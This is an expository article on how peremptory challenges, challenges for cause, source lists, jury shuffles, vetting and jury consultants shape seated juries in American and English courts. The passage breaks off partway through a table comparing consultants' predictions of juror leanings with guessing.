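# Peremptory Challenges and the Shaping of Randomly Drawn Jury Panels

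## From a random list to a seated jury

A peremptory challenge lets a party to a trial remove a potential juror without giving a reason. American lawyers usually call it a strike. In most of the United States, each side has a fixed number of strikes, which it uses near the end of jury selection. By then the court has drawn names at random, summoned people to the courthouse and dismissed those who cannot serve. The jury is therefore only partly random, because officials, judges, lawyers and the potential jurors themselves all influence who drops out between the draw and the swearing-in.

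### The draw and the summons

Selection begins with a source list, the register from which a court draws names at random. Voters and licensed drivers usually make up most of it. The New York State Unified Court System's *2019 Annual Report Pursuant to Section 528 of the Judiciary Law* (2019) lists the motor vehicle department and the board of elections among that state's sources, and qualified people who appear on none of the registers can volunteer online. An outside vendor merges the files and removes duplicates, people under 18 and people who live in other states. People choose which registers to use, but not which individuals to include. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Swain v. Alabama* (1965) describes a different method used around 1960 in Talladega County, Alabama, where three commissioners compiled a roll of about 2,500 names from some 16,400 men over 21. The chief commissioner took some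 of his names from the customers of his paint store.

Courts organize the random draw in one of two ways. *Performance Measures for Jury Operations* (Hannaford-Agor and Moffett, 2023) describes both, using a survey by the National Center for State Courts, a research and support body for state judges and administrators. A one-step court draws names and mails each person a summons and an eligibility questionnaire. A two-step court draws names and mails only the questionnaire, lists the people who qualify, and makes a second draw from that list when it needs jurors.

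After the draw, people drop out for reasons that have little to do with chance. Statutes typically require jurors to be adult citizens who live locally, speak fluent English and have no felony conviction. Some people may claim an exemption, for instance as the sole caregiver of a small child, and others ask the court to excuse them because of illness or financial hardship, or to postpone their service. In one-step courts in 2019, the post office returned 12% of summonses as undeliverable, and another 14% of the people summoned did not respond or did not appear.

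State courts mailed about 37.3 million summonses in 2019 to fill 125,222 jury trials, or 297 per trial, according to *Volume and Frequency of Jury Trials in State Courts* (Hannaford-Agor and Moffett, 2023). *The Effect of Jury Selection on Convictions by Race* (Halper and Kashner, 2024), which summarizes the survey, reports that more than 16 million of the people summoned were qualified and available, and fewer than 1.3 million were sworn in as jurors. The 16 million is a rough number, since it matches the 44% yield of one-step courts applied to every summons in the country.

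About half of the 16 million never reached a courtroom. Courts told about a third of their available jurors not to report, often because a case had settled or a defendant had pleaded guilty, and nearly a quarter of those who did report were never sent to a courtroom. The survey's averages imply that about 8 million people reached a courtroom and that judges or lawyers removed roughly 2 million of them there. Many courts supplied no data, so these estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude. They still suggest that more people are removed in the courtroom than end up serving.

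### In the courtroom

The panel, or venire, is the group of possible jurors whom a court sends to one courtroom for one case. City courts often keep a shared pool and assign people from it to courtrooms at random, while a rural court may summon a panel for a single trial. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Criminal Jury Selection Procedures* provide for panel members to be numbered at random. Those with the lowest numbers sit in the jury box, and everyone else sits behind in sequence. Once all removals are over, the people who remain become jurors in the order of the randomized list, so the court probably won't need a person near the bottom. In the year to September 2023, an average of 48.8 people were present for each jury that the federal trial courts selected. The U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts—National Petit Juror Service* reports that 22.4% of them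 (about 11 people per panel) were selected as jurors and 36.8% (about 18) were removed by a challenge of some kind. The court did not need the remaining 40.8% (about 20).

Voir dire is the questioning of the panel. Lawyers usually translate the Anglo-Norman phrase as "to speak the truth". The judge mostly controls who asks the questions and for how long. In reports on 5,681 trials, lawyers did most or all of the questioning in 49% of state trials but only 17% of federal ones, and the median session lasted two hours (Hannaford-Agor and Moffett, 2023, *Voir Dire Practices in U.S. Courts*).

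The answers can support a challenge for cause, a request to remove a juror for a stated reason. The judge grants it only if satisfied that the person cannot judge the case impartially. A juror might admit to a bias or be unwilling to impose a punishment that the law provides. In capital cases, such unwillingness is the basis of death qualification, the removal of people whose views on the death penalty would impair their performance as jurors. Challenges for cause are unlimited in number. In Idaho, the clerk randomly draws another name from the panel each time one succeeds.

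Peremptory strikes come last. A party needs no reason for a strike, and the judge has no say over it unless the other side makes a Batson objection, a claim that the strike was based on race or sex. *Striking the Peremptory Strike* (2025), an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, describes challenges for cause as unlimited but subject to a judge's finding of bias, and strikes as limited by statute but mostly free of scrutiny. The main check on strikes is therefore their number rather than a judge's ruling. Courts differ in when the parties must decide on strikes. Under a struck procedure, the parties question the whole panel before they use any strikes. Under a strike-and-replace procedure, they see jurors one at a time or in small groups and must decide whether to strike them before seeing the next.

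| Type of trial | Strikes for prosecution or plaintiff | Strikes for defense |
|---|---|---|
| Federal, capital | 20 | 20 |
| Federal, other felony | 6 | 10 |
| Federal, misdemeanor | 3 | 3 |
| Federal, civil | 3 | 3 |
| State median, non-capital felony | 6 | 6 |
| New Jersey, non-capital felony | 20 | 20 |
| Idaho, death or life sentence possible | 10 | 10 |
| Idaho, other felony | 6 | 6 |
| Idaho, misdemeanor | 4 | 4 |
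| Arizona, since 2022 | 0 | 0 |

The federal criminal numbers come from Rule 24(b) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. The Supreme Court reprinted the rule in a note to *Swain*, and a federal court later quoted the same felony numbers, six and ten, in *United States v. Paitsel*. The civil figure is in the U.S. Code's *Challenges* (2023), and Idaho's numbers are in the Idaho Supreme Court's *I.C.R. 24. Trial Jurors*. Halper and Kashner report the state median, and Hannaford-Agor and Moffett report the figures for New Jersey and Arizona, the two extremes. Defendants tried together in a federal case normally share one allotment, although the judge may grant them more.

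The people who remain are the seated jury. All but three states use twelve jurors for felonies, but many use smaller juries for misdemeanors and civil cases, which is why the average jury in 2019 had 10.2 members. The median state allowance is six strikes per side, so if both sides use all of them, the lawyers remove twelve people, as many as sit on a full jury. In a federal felony trial they can remove sixteen.

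### English origins and American growth

Medieval English law let a defendant in a felony trial remove 35 jurors without explanation, and it let the Crown remove as many as it liked. An ordinance of 1305 took that power from the Crown and required its lawyers to give a definite cause. Judges then restored most of the power by reading the ordinance to let the prosecutor make a juror "stand aside" (or "stand by") until the court had gone through the entire panel. The Crown had to give a cause only if too few jurors then remained. With a large enough panel it never had to, and in one period it could sift through more than three hundred names. Parliament cut the defendant's allowance to 20 in the 1530s, except for high treason, and by the middle of the twentieth century it was seven. England abolished peremptory challenges in 1988.

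Defendants seem to have rarely used peremptory challenges. Anderson's *Peremptory Challenges at the Turn of the Nineteenth Century* (2020) collects the findings of historians who searched trial records, one of whom found no trace of challenges in routine trials of the late fourteenth century. Defendants probably held back because they often had no lawyer, and a court could make them object in person to men who were usually their social superiors. They also had almost no basis for deciding whom to challenge, because English judges refused to let anyone ask jurors about prejudice. One court in 1696 thought it shameful to make a man disclose that he had made up his mind before hearing the case.

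American law started from the English model and then steadily shifted in the prosecution's favor. In 1790 Congress gave defendants 35 strikes in treason trials and 20 in other capital cases, and gave the government none. Federal prosecutors got their first statutory strikes in 1865, five against the defendant's 20 in the most serious cases. By 1870 most states, and perhaps all, had also granted prosecutors strikes, generally at least half as many as the defendant had. *Arizona's Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* connects this growth with emancipation, which made it possible in principle for Black citizens to sit on juries. Emancipation explains the later use of prosecution strikes better than their origin, because some of the statutes that the Supreme Court cites in *Swain* predate it, including ones from California in the early 1850s and Pennsylvania in 1860.

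American practice departed further from England's in how jurors were questioned. At first, American courts let lawyers question jurors to find grounds for a challenge for cause. Lawyers used the answers to choose their strikes, and judges soon allowed questions asked only for that purpose. Strikes also spread to misdemeanor and civil trials during the nineteenth century. Anderson attributes much of this to American panels, which were more mixed in religion, origin and class than English ones and so gave lawyers more differences on which to base strikes. An 1885 trial manual told its readers to study the attitudes of races, political parties, religious denominations and secret societies. The right to strike jurors is very old, and its defenders often appeal to its age, but the practice of questioning people at length and then removing the unpromising ones developed in nineteenth-century America.

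### What strikes are for

Courts and commentators repeatedly give two purposes for peremptory challenges. The first is to remove jurors at the extremes, whom a party has reason to fear but whose answers would not justify removing them for cause. The second is to make the verdict acceptable to both sides, since each helped choose the jury. The Supreme Court endorsed both purposes in *Swain* and added that peremptory challenges leave lawyers freer to ask probing questions, because they can later strike a juror whom the questions annoy.

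Leshem, in a note for the *Yale Law Journal*, takes the second purpose furthest and compares jury selection to an election. Voters get a say in who governs them, which helps to justify the state's power over them, and on this view parties get a say in who judges them for the same reason. The analogy helps explain why a defendant might get more strikes than the prosecution, or why both sides might get more when the charge is graver. These rules make more sense if strikes are a kind of vote and the defendant has more at stake than if strikes only filter out bias, since a biased juror is just as biased in a small case.

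There is little direct evidence that strikes make verdicts more acceptable. In the survey by Hannaford-Agor and Moffett, 84% of respondents agreed that the seated jurors in their latest trial were fair and impartial, but agreement was lower where the lawyers had used all their strikes. The lower agreement need not count against strikes, because a lawyer facing a hostile panel will use every strike and end up less satisfied. The respondents were also judges and lawyers, not the parties and the public whose acceptance the theory is about.

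Both purposes are hard to reconcile with a jury drawn at random. The Sixth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, as the Supreme Court reads it, requires that juries come from a fair cross section of the community, although no defendant is entitled to a jury that mirrors the community. McMurdie and colleagues object that it makes little sense to insist on a representative panel and then let the parties work toward an unrepresentative jury. (McMurdie, a judge on the Arizona Court of Appeals, had petitioned to end strikes in that state.) The usual reply is that a random draw will sometimes produce a few partisans, and strikes correct for this. But each side wants the most favorable jury it can get and has no reason to strike only partisans, so the argument depends on the two sides' efforts roughly cancelling out.

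Lawyers also know little about prospective jurors, so they guess from group membership. The Supreme Court acknowledged in *Swain* that race, religion, nationality and occupation were common grounds for strikes. The prosecutor in that case had struck all six Black men available to serve, and the Court let the conviction stand. The Court did not forbid strikes based on race in an individual case until *Batson v. Kentucky* in 1986.

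The Constitution does not require peremptory strikes. The Supreme Court said in *Ross v. Oklahoma* (1988), in a passage that McMurdie and colleagues quote, that they "are not of constitutional dimension". Rule 24(b) provides for them in federal criminal trials, and statutes or court rules provide for them in the states. Whoever writes those provisions can therefore raise the number of strikes, lower it or set it at zero, as Arizona's highest court did for trials beginning in 2022.

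## Removals before the strikes: lists, excusals, challenges for cause and vetting

Even without peremptory strikes, juries would not match their communities, because gaps in the source list, non-response and dismissals by judges shape the panel first. A party in Texas can also have the order of the panel redrawn after seeing it, and English prosecutors can check jurors against police and security files in a few kinds of case.

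### Who reaches the panel

Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, draws potential jurors from registered voters and holders of a state driver's license or identification card, so the court cannot summon anyone outside these groups. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2021), in *Unequal Jury Representation and Its Consequences*, cite a 2013 newspaper report that fewer than a third of the people summoned there turned up. The post office returned 20% of the summonses, and more than 35% of those summoned never responded. Texas also exempts people over 70, students and primary caretakers, and others probably stay away because they cannot miss work or do not trust the courts.

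In a 2022 study, Anwar and colleagues examined records of 299,945 people on panels for felony trials between 2005 and 2012. For each of 129 zip codes, they divided its share of all panel members by its share of the county's population over 16. A ratio of 1 means a zip code supplies panel members in proportion to that population. A quarter of the zip codes had ratios below 0.61, and a quarter had ratios above 1.39. Median family income averaged about $38,000 in the under-represented zip codes and about $77,000 in the over-represented ones. Black residents made up 26% of the population in the under-represented zip codes, compared with 10% in the over-represented ones.

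The ratios for seated juries were spread about as widely as those for panels, so most of the imbalance existed before the lawyers began questioning jurors. However, the ratios are for zip codes, and the court did not record jurors' race. Lawyers could have struck Black and white residents of the same zip code at different rates without changing the ratios much. The data also do not distinguish gaps in the source list from non-response. Eligibility rules probably explain some of the shortfall, since the population count includes non-citizens and a quarter of the residents of under-represented zip codes were born abroad.

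Anwar and colleagues used the court's random assignment of panels to test whether the imbalance affects trials. Each panel had about 65 people, and some defendants happened to get more people from over-represented neighborhoods than others did. The researchers checked whether the makeup of panels was related to the characteristics of defendants and cases, and found no more connections than chance would produce. They then compared outcomes in 734 trials in which the defendant could get life in prison and the jury, as Texas allows, set the sentence. Among the 436 Black defendants, replacing ten percent of the panel (six or seven people) with residents of the most over-represented zip codes went with a sentence about nine years longer and a chance of a life sentence about nine percentage points higher. They found no statistically significant effect for white or Hispanic defendants, though those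 samples were much smaller.

Anwar and colleagues also simulated panels that matched the county's population. The average sentence for Black defendants, with acquittals counted as zero and life sentences as 99 years, fell from 37 years to 22. The proportion given life sentences fell from about 11% to 2%. They acknowledge that these reductions are upper bounds, because they used population counts from 2000 and so exaggerated the over-representation of fast-growing suburbs. The simulation also assumes that the added jurors would behave like the neighbors who already respond, which is another reason the direction of the effect is more convincing than its size.

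Their preferred remedy is to mail extra summonses to under-represented zip codes, which a few jurisdictions already do. This works whether the shortfall comes from the list, the mail or the eligibility rules, while a longer source list does not address people ignoring a summons.

### The fair cross-section rule

The main legal limit on such imbalances is the Sixth Amendment's fair cross-section requirement. The Supreme Court applied it in *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975) to a state that called women for jury service only if they had volunteered. In *Duren v. Missouri* (1979), the Court struck down a milder rule that excused any woman who asked.

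*Duren* supplies the test that courts still use. A challenger must show that:

1. the missing group is a "distinctive" group in the community;
2. its share of the panels is not fair and reasonable in relation to its share of the community;
3. the shortfall results from systematic exclusion in the selection process.

The challenger does not have to belong to the group or prove that anyone intended to exclude it. If the challenger succeeds on all three points, the state must show that the practice clearly advances a significant state interest. States still have broad discretion over whom to exempt or excuse, according to the Civil Jury Project, a research program at New York University.

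The second part of the test requires measuring the gap between a group's share of the community and its share of the jury pool. Absolute disparity is the first share minus the second. Comparative disparity is that difference divided by the group's share of the community. The National Center for State Courts' *A Primer on Fair Cross Section* (2010) gives the figures for *Duren*, in which women were 46% of the community and 15% of the pool. The absolute disparity was 31 percentage points, and the comparative disparity was 31/46, or 67%, which means about two thirds of the women expected in the pool were missing.

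The two measures can give conflicting results when the group is small. In *Berghuis v. Smith*, a Michigan case the Supreme Court decided in 2010, Black people were 7.28% of those eligible and 6% of the pool, according to Welty's *Fair Cross Section*. The last row below is a hypothetical in which the same county has no Black jurors.

| Case | Share of community | Share of pool | Absolute disparity | Comparative disparity | Missing from a panel of 50 |
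|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Duren* | 46% | 15% | 31 points | 67% | 15.5 people |
| *Smith* | 7.28% | 6% | 1.28 points | 18% | 0.6 people |
| *Smith*, if total exclusion | 7.28% | 0% | 7.28 points | 100% | 3.6 people |

A court that tolerated absolute disparities of up to ten points would have to accept total exclusion in such a county. Comparative disparity avoids this problem, but it can make the absence of less than one person from a panel look serious. A third method compares the shortfall with the variation that chance would produce. If a court draws *n* people at random and the group's share of the community is *p*, the standard deviation of the group's count is √(*np*(1 − *p*)). With *Smith*'s percentages and a pool of 1,000, the group is about 13 people short and the standard deviation is 8, so chance could easily explain the shortfall. With the same percentages and a pool of 10,000,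 the shortfall is nearly five standard deviations, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. This method tests whether chance could explain a gap but doesn't measure how large the gap is, which is a good reason to use all three methods, as *Representative Cross Section* (2026) recommends.

The UNC School of Government notes that the Supreme Court called each of the measures in *Smith* imperfect and declined to choose one or set a threshold. Smith lost on the third part of the test, which requires systematic exclusion. The county had sent jurors to local misdemeanor courts first and given the felony court whoever remained. Court officials believed that the local courts "swallowed up" most of the minority jurors, and they changed the system soon after the trial. The Supreme Court still held that a federal appeals court, which had to defer to the state courts, was wrong to find systematic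 exclusion. A defendant in Harris County would probably also have difficulty proving it, because many of the missing jurors there received a summons and did not answer it.

The rule covers panels but not seated juries. In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), the Supreme Court explained that nobody could give every defendant a truly representative jury of twelve. Even a perfectly random draw of twelve eligible people in Smith's county would include no Black juror about 40% of the time. The Court added that it had never used the rule to invalidate strikes or challenges for cause.

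### Challenges for cause and rehabilitation

Under the standard that the Supreme Court set in *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961), a juror who already has an opinion about the case can still qualify as impartial if they can put it aside and decide on the evidence. The trial judge decides whether the juror can do this, mostly from the juror's own account.

Much therefore depends on how the judge words the question. Suppose a panel member has a brother in the police and says she tends to believe officers, so the defense challenges her for cause. The judge might ask, "If I instruct you to weigh an officer's testimony like anyone else's, can you do that?" If she says yes, the judge can refuse the challenge. This questioning, which lawyers call rehabilitation, sometimes only clears up a careless answer. But it makes the expected answer obvious, and few people want to tell a judge in open court that they cannot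 be fair. Even a sincere yes may be wrong, because people are often poor judges of their own biases.

A judge may have practical reasons to keep a challenged juror, since each successful challenge shrinks the panel and a court that runs out of panel members has to find more. When the judge refuses a challenge, the party must either accept the juror or use a strike. Strikes therefore partly make up for weak rulings on cause, and when Arizona abolished them it also rewrote its rule on cause. Appeals courts sometimes reverse convictions over wrongly refused challenges. In *Johnson v. State* (2001), Texas's highest criminal court did so because the refusals had left the defendant with two jurors he could otherwise have avoided.

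In England, a party challenging a juror for cause must present some evidence of bias when it makes the challenge and bears the burden of proof, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Jury Vetting*. An American lawyer can first question prospective jurors and look for grounds in their answers.

### Death qualification

Challenges for cause change the panel most visibly in capital cases. In *Witherspoon v. Illinois* (1968), the Supreme Court stopped states from removing everyone with scruples about the death penalty, which had produced juries "uncommonly willing to condemn a man to die." States could still remove people who would never vote for death. In *Wainwright v. Witt* (1985), the Court adopted a more flexible standard, allowing removal when a person's views would "prevent or substantially impair" the performance of a juror's duties. Opponents of the death penalty can serve if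 they clearly promise to set their beliefs aside, as rehabilitated jurors do.

In capital cases, the same jury usually decides guilt before it considers the sentence. When Ardia McCree was tried in Arkansas for killing a shop owner during a robbery, the judge removed eight prospective jurors who said they could never vote for death. The remaining jurors convicted him but rejected the death penalty, and he received life without parole. McCree argued that people who oppose the death penalty are also less likely to convict, so removing them had biased the jury towards a guilty verdict.

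He introduced 15 studies, six of which tried to measure the effect on verdicts. Three of the six predated *Witherspoon*, and the Court had found them too tentative in that case. The newer three used a national poll of 2,068 adults, 288 Californians eligible for jury service, and 211 employees of one company in New York. Two lower courts found this evidence persuasive. The Supreme Court objected that none of the people in the newer studies were jurors in a real case, and that only the Californian study included deliberation. Five of the six studies also failed to separate out "nullifiers", whom the state may remove in any event because they oppose the death penalty so strongly that they could not judge guilt fairly either.

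The objection about nullifiers is weaker than the Court suggested. In the one study that counted them separately, they were about 37% of the people whom death qualification would exclude, so by that estimate the other 63% could have judged guilt fairly. Justice Marshall, in dissent, put the number of such people at 11% to 17% or more of all potential jurors, and noted that Black people and women were over-represented among them. The racial pattern has persisted, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Black History Forty Years After Supreme Court Upheld Death Qualification of Juries*. In the Mississippi capital trial of Terry Pitchford, removals for cause eliminated most of the Black panel members before the prosecutor used a strike. The studies in *Lockhart* make it likely that death-qualified juries are somewhat more willing to convict, but they cannot show how many verdicts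 would change.

In its main reply, the Court assumed that the studies were right and upheld death qualification anyway. It held that people who share an attitude that impairs their work as jurors are not a "distinctive" group, and that a jury is impartial if each of its members is. McCree admitted that the same twelve people could have ended up on his jury through the "luck of the draw", and the Court could not see why that jury would be unfair because the state had assembled it instead.

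That argument holds for a single jury but not for death qualification as a procedure. Chance would produce a jury with no firm opponents of the death penalty in some trials, whereas death qualification aims to produce such a jury in every capital trial. The Court had a stronger argument about the consequences of McCree's theory. If the Constitution required a balance of viewpoints, judges would have to count Democrats and Republicans, young and old, and peremptory strikes would probably have to end.

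### The Texas jury shuffle

The order of a panel matters because the people near the front are the most likely to serve. In Texas criminal trials, either side can ask for the panel to be shuffled under Article 35.11 (*Preparation of List*) of the Texas Code of Criminal Procedure. The lawyers may look at the seated panel before they ask and need not give a reason, and the judge cannot refuse a timely request. Gallagher (2004) wrote in *Abolishing the Texas Jury Shuffle* that the other 49 states had already dropped the practice.

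Although a shuffle produces a random order, a lawyer can gain an advantage by choosing when to ask for one. A single roll of a die averages 3.5, but someone who gets one reroll and uses it on any score of three or less averages 4.25, even though every roll is fair. In the same way, a lawyer can keep an order that looks favorable and replace one that does not. When making that choice, the lawyer has little to go on except appearance, which includes race and sex.

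Dallas prosecutors used the shuffle this way in the capital trial that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005). The trial court dismissed anyone the lawyers had not questioned by the end of the week, so people at the back might never be considered. In the second week, the prosecutors shuffled when several Black panel members were sitting near the front. In the third week, they shuffled when the first four were Black. The defense then shuffled again, which brought Black members back to the front, and the judge refused the prosecutors another shuffle. The prosecutors never offered a race-neutral reason, and the Supreme Court counted their shuffles as evidence of discrimination. Texas's highest criminal court has since read the statute to allow one side or the other to shuffle, but not both.

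A defendant who is wrongly denied a shuffle may still lose on appeal. In *Ford v. State* (2002), a trial judge refused a proper request without explanation. The prosecution conceded that a shuffle would very probably have produced a different jury, and that nobody could know whether that jury would have been more likely to convict. The majority called the error harmless. Holcomb dissented, arguing that the ruling in effect repealed the shuffle statute (*Chadrick S. Ford v. The State of Texas*).

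### Vetting jurors in England

English lawyers ask jurors very little, but the Crown has sometimes checked official records on them. In 1978, Aubrey, Berry and Campbell, two journalists and a former signals intelligence operator, were on trial under the Official Secrets Act in what became known as the ABC trial. It emerged by accident that the prosecution had checked the jury list against criminal records and the files of Special Branch, the police unit that dealt with political and security matters. The Attorney General then published the guidelines for such checks and acknowledged 25 cases in three years, according to *Juries* (Berlins, 1979).

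The checks mattered because the Crown could still make any number of jurors stand by, while a defendant now had only three peremptory challenges and no access to the files. According to Hansard (1979), the official record of debates, a minister told Parliament that prosecutors had a duty to warn the defense about a juror biased against it. But the prosecution decided what counted as bias. It is hard to tell from the outcomes of the 25 cases whether vetting helped the prosecution. Hansard (1978) lists one case in which every defendant was acquitted, nine in which all were convicted, twelve with mixed verdicts and three still undecided. The government had not recorded how many jurors it had set aside.

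A new Attorney General, Michael Havers, narrowed jury vetting in 1980. Checks of Special Branch files would need his personal authority, and he would allow them only in terrorist cases and in national security cases where the court was likely to hear evidence in private. Hansard (1980) also records his example of why the power was needed, a terrorist trial panel that had included the mistress of Michael X, who had been hanged in the West Indies the week before.

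Parliament abolished the defense's peremptory challenges in 1988 but kept the Crown's right to stand jurors by. *Jury vetting* (Attorney General's Office, 2012) limits that right to two situations. The first is when a juror is plainly unsuitable, such as someone who cannot read in a complex case, and the defense agrees to the removal. The second is when an authorized check in a terrorism or security case gives strong reason to think that a juror is a security risk, open to improper pressure or likely to be biased. The Attorney General must personally approve both the check and the removal. Prosecutors now keep a record of the jurors they set aside, but it goes to the Attorney General, and a defense lawyer who wants information from the files must still request it through the Director of Public Prosecutions.

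## What the parties learn about jurors: questioning, consultants and data tools

Most lawyers know very little about the jurors, and a lawyer who knows nothing about them might as well strike at random. Voir dire lasts a median of two hours, which gives each person on a panel of 49 about two and a half minutes. Since the 1970s, parties with money have also used opinion surveys, mock trials and background research, and companies now sell software that scores jurors. The better tests suggest that these methods beat guesswork, but not by much.

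### Questioning by judges and by lawyers

A judge who leads voir dire mostly asks whether jurors know anyone in the case and whether they can weigh the evidence impartially. Lawyers who lead it can explore beliefs, experiences and reactions to the dispute. Some judges also let them write a supplementary questionnaire for the panel. Supporters of lawyer-led questioning argue that lawyers know the case better and probe harder, while critics complain that it takes much longer. Morris Hoffman, a trial judge, raised a more basic objection in 2006, that in-depth voir dire lets lawyers "discover jurors they think are secretly biased in their clients' favor."

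In *Power to Bias?*, Lehmann and Smith (2013) tested whether lawyers with more power in voir dire get friendlier juries. They used records of felony trials in Los Angeles, the Bronx, Washington, D.C., and Maricopa County, Arizona, from 2000 and 2001, and their main analysis covers 1,883 jurors in 256 trials. Judges rated the lawyers' skill. After the trial, jurors reported on a seven-point scale which side they had favored just before deliberating. Jurors leaned further towards the defense where lawyers had more power in voir dire, and nearly all of this effect came from trials in which the defense lawyer was more skilled than the prosecutor.

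The racial makeup of the juries barely changed, by no more than one juror in twelve. Lehmann and Smith use a simple model to explain why that matters. Suppose both lawyers know only each juror's race, the defense prefers non-white jurors and the prosecution prefers white ones. If *a* is the non-white share of the panel, and *d* and *p* are the chances that a defense or prosecution attempt to remove someone succeeds, then the chance that a seated juror is non-white is

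*N* = *a*(1 − *p*) / [(1 − *d*) + *a*(*d* − *p*)].

If the panel is 40% non-white and the success rates are 50% for the defense and 30% for the prosecution, *N* is 48%. A skilled defense lawyer who relied on race would therefore visibly change the jury's racial makeup, but one who learned what individual jurors thought might not, because some white jurors would be better for the defense than some non-white ones. Lehmann and Smith conclude that, in at least some of the trials, lawyers used their freedom to learn about individuals.

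That reading is plausible, but others also fit the data. Jurors recalled their leanings after the verdict, which may have affected their memory. They had also sat through the whole trial, so a skilled lawyer may have persuaded them rather than selected them for their leanings. Lawyers can also use voir dire to persuade jurors, by building rapport with the panel and previewing the case.

Longer questioning helps only if jurors answer accurately. Dale Broeder, who studied voir dire in the 1960s, found it "grossly ineffective" at removing unfavorable jurors and even at drawing out the facts that would have identified them. Some jurors lie, but others forget, misunderstand a question put to fifty people at once, or keep quiet about something embarrassing in front of strangers. A written questionnaire reduces the embarrassment but doesn't allow follow-up questions.

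Another drawback of open questioning for a lawyer is that the opponent hears the answers too. A defense lawyer who gets a juror to express distrust of the police identifies a sympathetic juror but also shows the prosecutor whom to strike. Lawyers therefore have a reason to question the people they already want to remove and to leave the others alone. In the Mississippi trials of Curtis Flowers, a Black man whom the state tried six times for the same murders, the prosecutor asked an average of 29 questions to each Black panel member and one to each white juror who was seated, according to the American Statistical Association's *Batson's Blind Spot*. Someone who answers 29 questions is much more likely to say something that a lawyer can later cite as the reason for a strike.

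### From the Harrisburg Seven to a strike list

Jury consulting grew out of the defense of antiwar activists. In 1972 the federal government tried the Catholic priest Philip Berrigan and six others in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, on charges that included a plot to kidnap Henry Kissinger. The sociologist Jay Schulman, the psychologist Richard Christie and other volunteers surveyed local residents and advised the defense on which jurors to avoid. The jury deadlocked on the main charges. Admirers credited the survey, but no one can tell from a single trial what another jury would have done with the same evidence.

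Schulman and Christie then worked on the trial of American Indian Movement leaders over the occupation of Wounded Knee. In a 1974 MPR radio interview, *Jay Schulman and Richard Christie on Wounded Knee trial jury selection*, they linked the trial's move from South Dakota to St. Paul, Minnesota, to widespread prejudice against Native Americans, which the defense had documented with a statewide survey. Moving a trial changes the entire panel, so a survey can be more useful before jury selection than during it. Several of the Harrisburg volunteers founded the National Jury Project in 1975. Most of the paying customers for such research were law firms with corporate clients or with large claims against companies.

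The method, which its practitioners call scientific jury selection, usually has five steps:

1. Consultants survey several hundred people who live where the trial will take place. They describe the case and ask about verdicts, attitudes and background.
2. They look for characteristics that go with favoring one side and combine them into a profile of good and bad jurors.
3. They present a short version of the case to mock jurors, both to check the profile and to find out which arguments work.
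4. Once the court releases the names of the panel, they rate each person against the profile, using questionnaires, answers in court and sometimes outside research.
5. The lawyer ranks the panel by these ratings and strikes from the bottom, after trying to remove the worst jurors for cause.

If the survey shows that older men sympathize with the defendant more than younger women do, the defense strikes the younger woman and keeps the older man. Ford (2010) uses this example in *Modeling the Effects of Peremptory Challenges on Jury Selection and Jury Verdicts* and observes that the lawyer is still relying on a stereotype, though one that somebody has checked against data. Some consultants also drive past jurors' homes and interview their acquaintances, according to Pacific Standard's *The Unscientific Science of Jury Selection*.

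Anyone can work as a jury consultant, because the profession has no uniform credentials or training standards. Most consultant research also stays private. *Jury Consultants and Empirical Social Science* (Heise and Heise, 2026) suggests that clients should demand more openness about methods in their contracts and that law schools should teach lawyers to evaluate the services they buy. These changes would help clients, but outsiders would still see few of the consultants' failures.

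### How well anyone predicts votes

Hans Zeisel and Shari Seidman Diamond ran the best-known test of lawyers' judgment, published in 1978. In each of twelve criminal trials at the federal court in Chicago, they seated two extra juries that heard the evidence and voted, one made up of people the lawyers had struck and one drawn at random from the jury pool without questioning. The struck jurors' votes let the researchers estimate how the original jury would have split if the lawyers had used no strikes.

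They scored each lawyer from −100, for striking exactly the wrong people, to +100, for striking exactly the right ones. Prosecutors averaged −0.5, so their strikes brought them almost no benefit overall. Defense lawyers averaged +17, but Ford calculates that a score this far from zero would occur by chance about one time in ten. Individual scores ranged from −61 to +62 for prosecutors and from −62 to +48 for the defense. In two of the twelve trials, the defense performed well and the prosecution performed badly, and the estimated probability of conviction fell by 30% and 72%. Both trials ended in acquittals that the judge considered unjustified. In one of them, the jury started at eight to four for acquittal, but would have started at eight to four for conviction if neither side had used strikes.

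Twelve trials are a small sample, and the extra jurors knew their votes would not affect the outcome. Federal judges also tend to question jurors themselves, so the lawyers probably learned little about them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about strikes based on little information than about what a well-informed lawyer could do.

Michael Finkelstein and Bruce Levin reached a similar conclusion in 1997 without needing to know how anyone voted. In sixteen federal criminal trials in New York, the two sides submitted their strikes at the same time, without seeing each other's. If both lawyers could tell which side a juror favored, they would almost never strike the same person. They struck the same person surprisingly often, and Finkelstein and Levin estimated that nearly all the strikes were guesses.

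Survey methods do somewhat better. In a 1980 experiment, 367 actual jurors listened to recordings of four simulated trials, and models that combined their attitudes and personal characteristics explained between 5% and 16% of the variation in the verdicts they preferred. Even a weak predictor has some use. If jurors are evenly divided and a lawyer sorts them into two equal groups, explaining 5% of the variation means placing roughly 61% of them correctly, and explaining 16% means placing roughly 70% correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

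Ellsworth points out in *Some steps between attitudes and verdicts* that most juries are not unanimous on their first ballot. Jurors who heard the same evidence disagree, so they must differ in some way that matters, but general questions about personality and background don't measure it well. The low percentages therefore don't justify some commentators' conclusion that the evidence decides nearly everything and jurors hardly matter.

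Diamond and Hans (2023), in *Fair Juries*, conclude that in civil cases demographic traits are usually weak predictors of bias and attitudes to the specific issues are stronger ones, so the parties learn more by asking jurors about the case itself. For the same reason, consultants can't reuse a juror profile that worked in an earlier case. Diamond (1990), in *Scientific Jury Selection*, found that research had identified no type of juror who reliably favors one side across different cases, and described the method's success as modest. A later review, *The Utility of Scientific Jury Selection*, concluded that the method may have some use but that the studies were too flawed to settle the question.

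*Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of consultants with software. The researchers recruited 410 mock jurors online, each of whom filled in a questionnaire, read a summary of a wrongful-termination case and chose a side. Three professional consultants predicted the choices from the questionnaires. The researchers trained two standard statistical models on 273 of the jurors and tested both the models and the consultants on the remaining 137.

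| Method | Share of 137 jurors predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the plaintiff | about 57% |
| Majority vote of three consultants | 69.3% |
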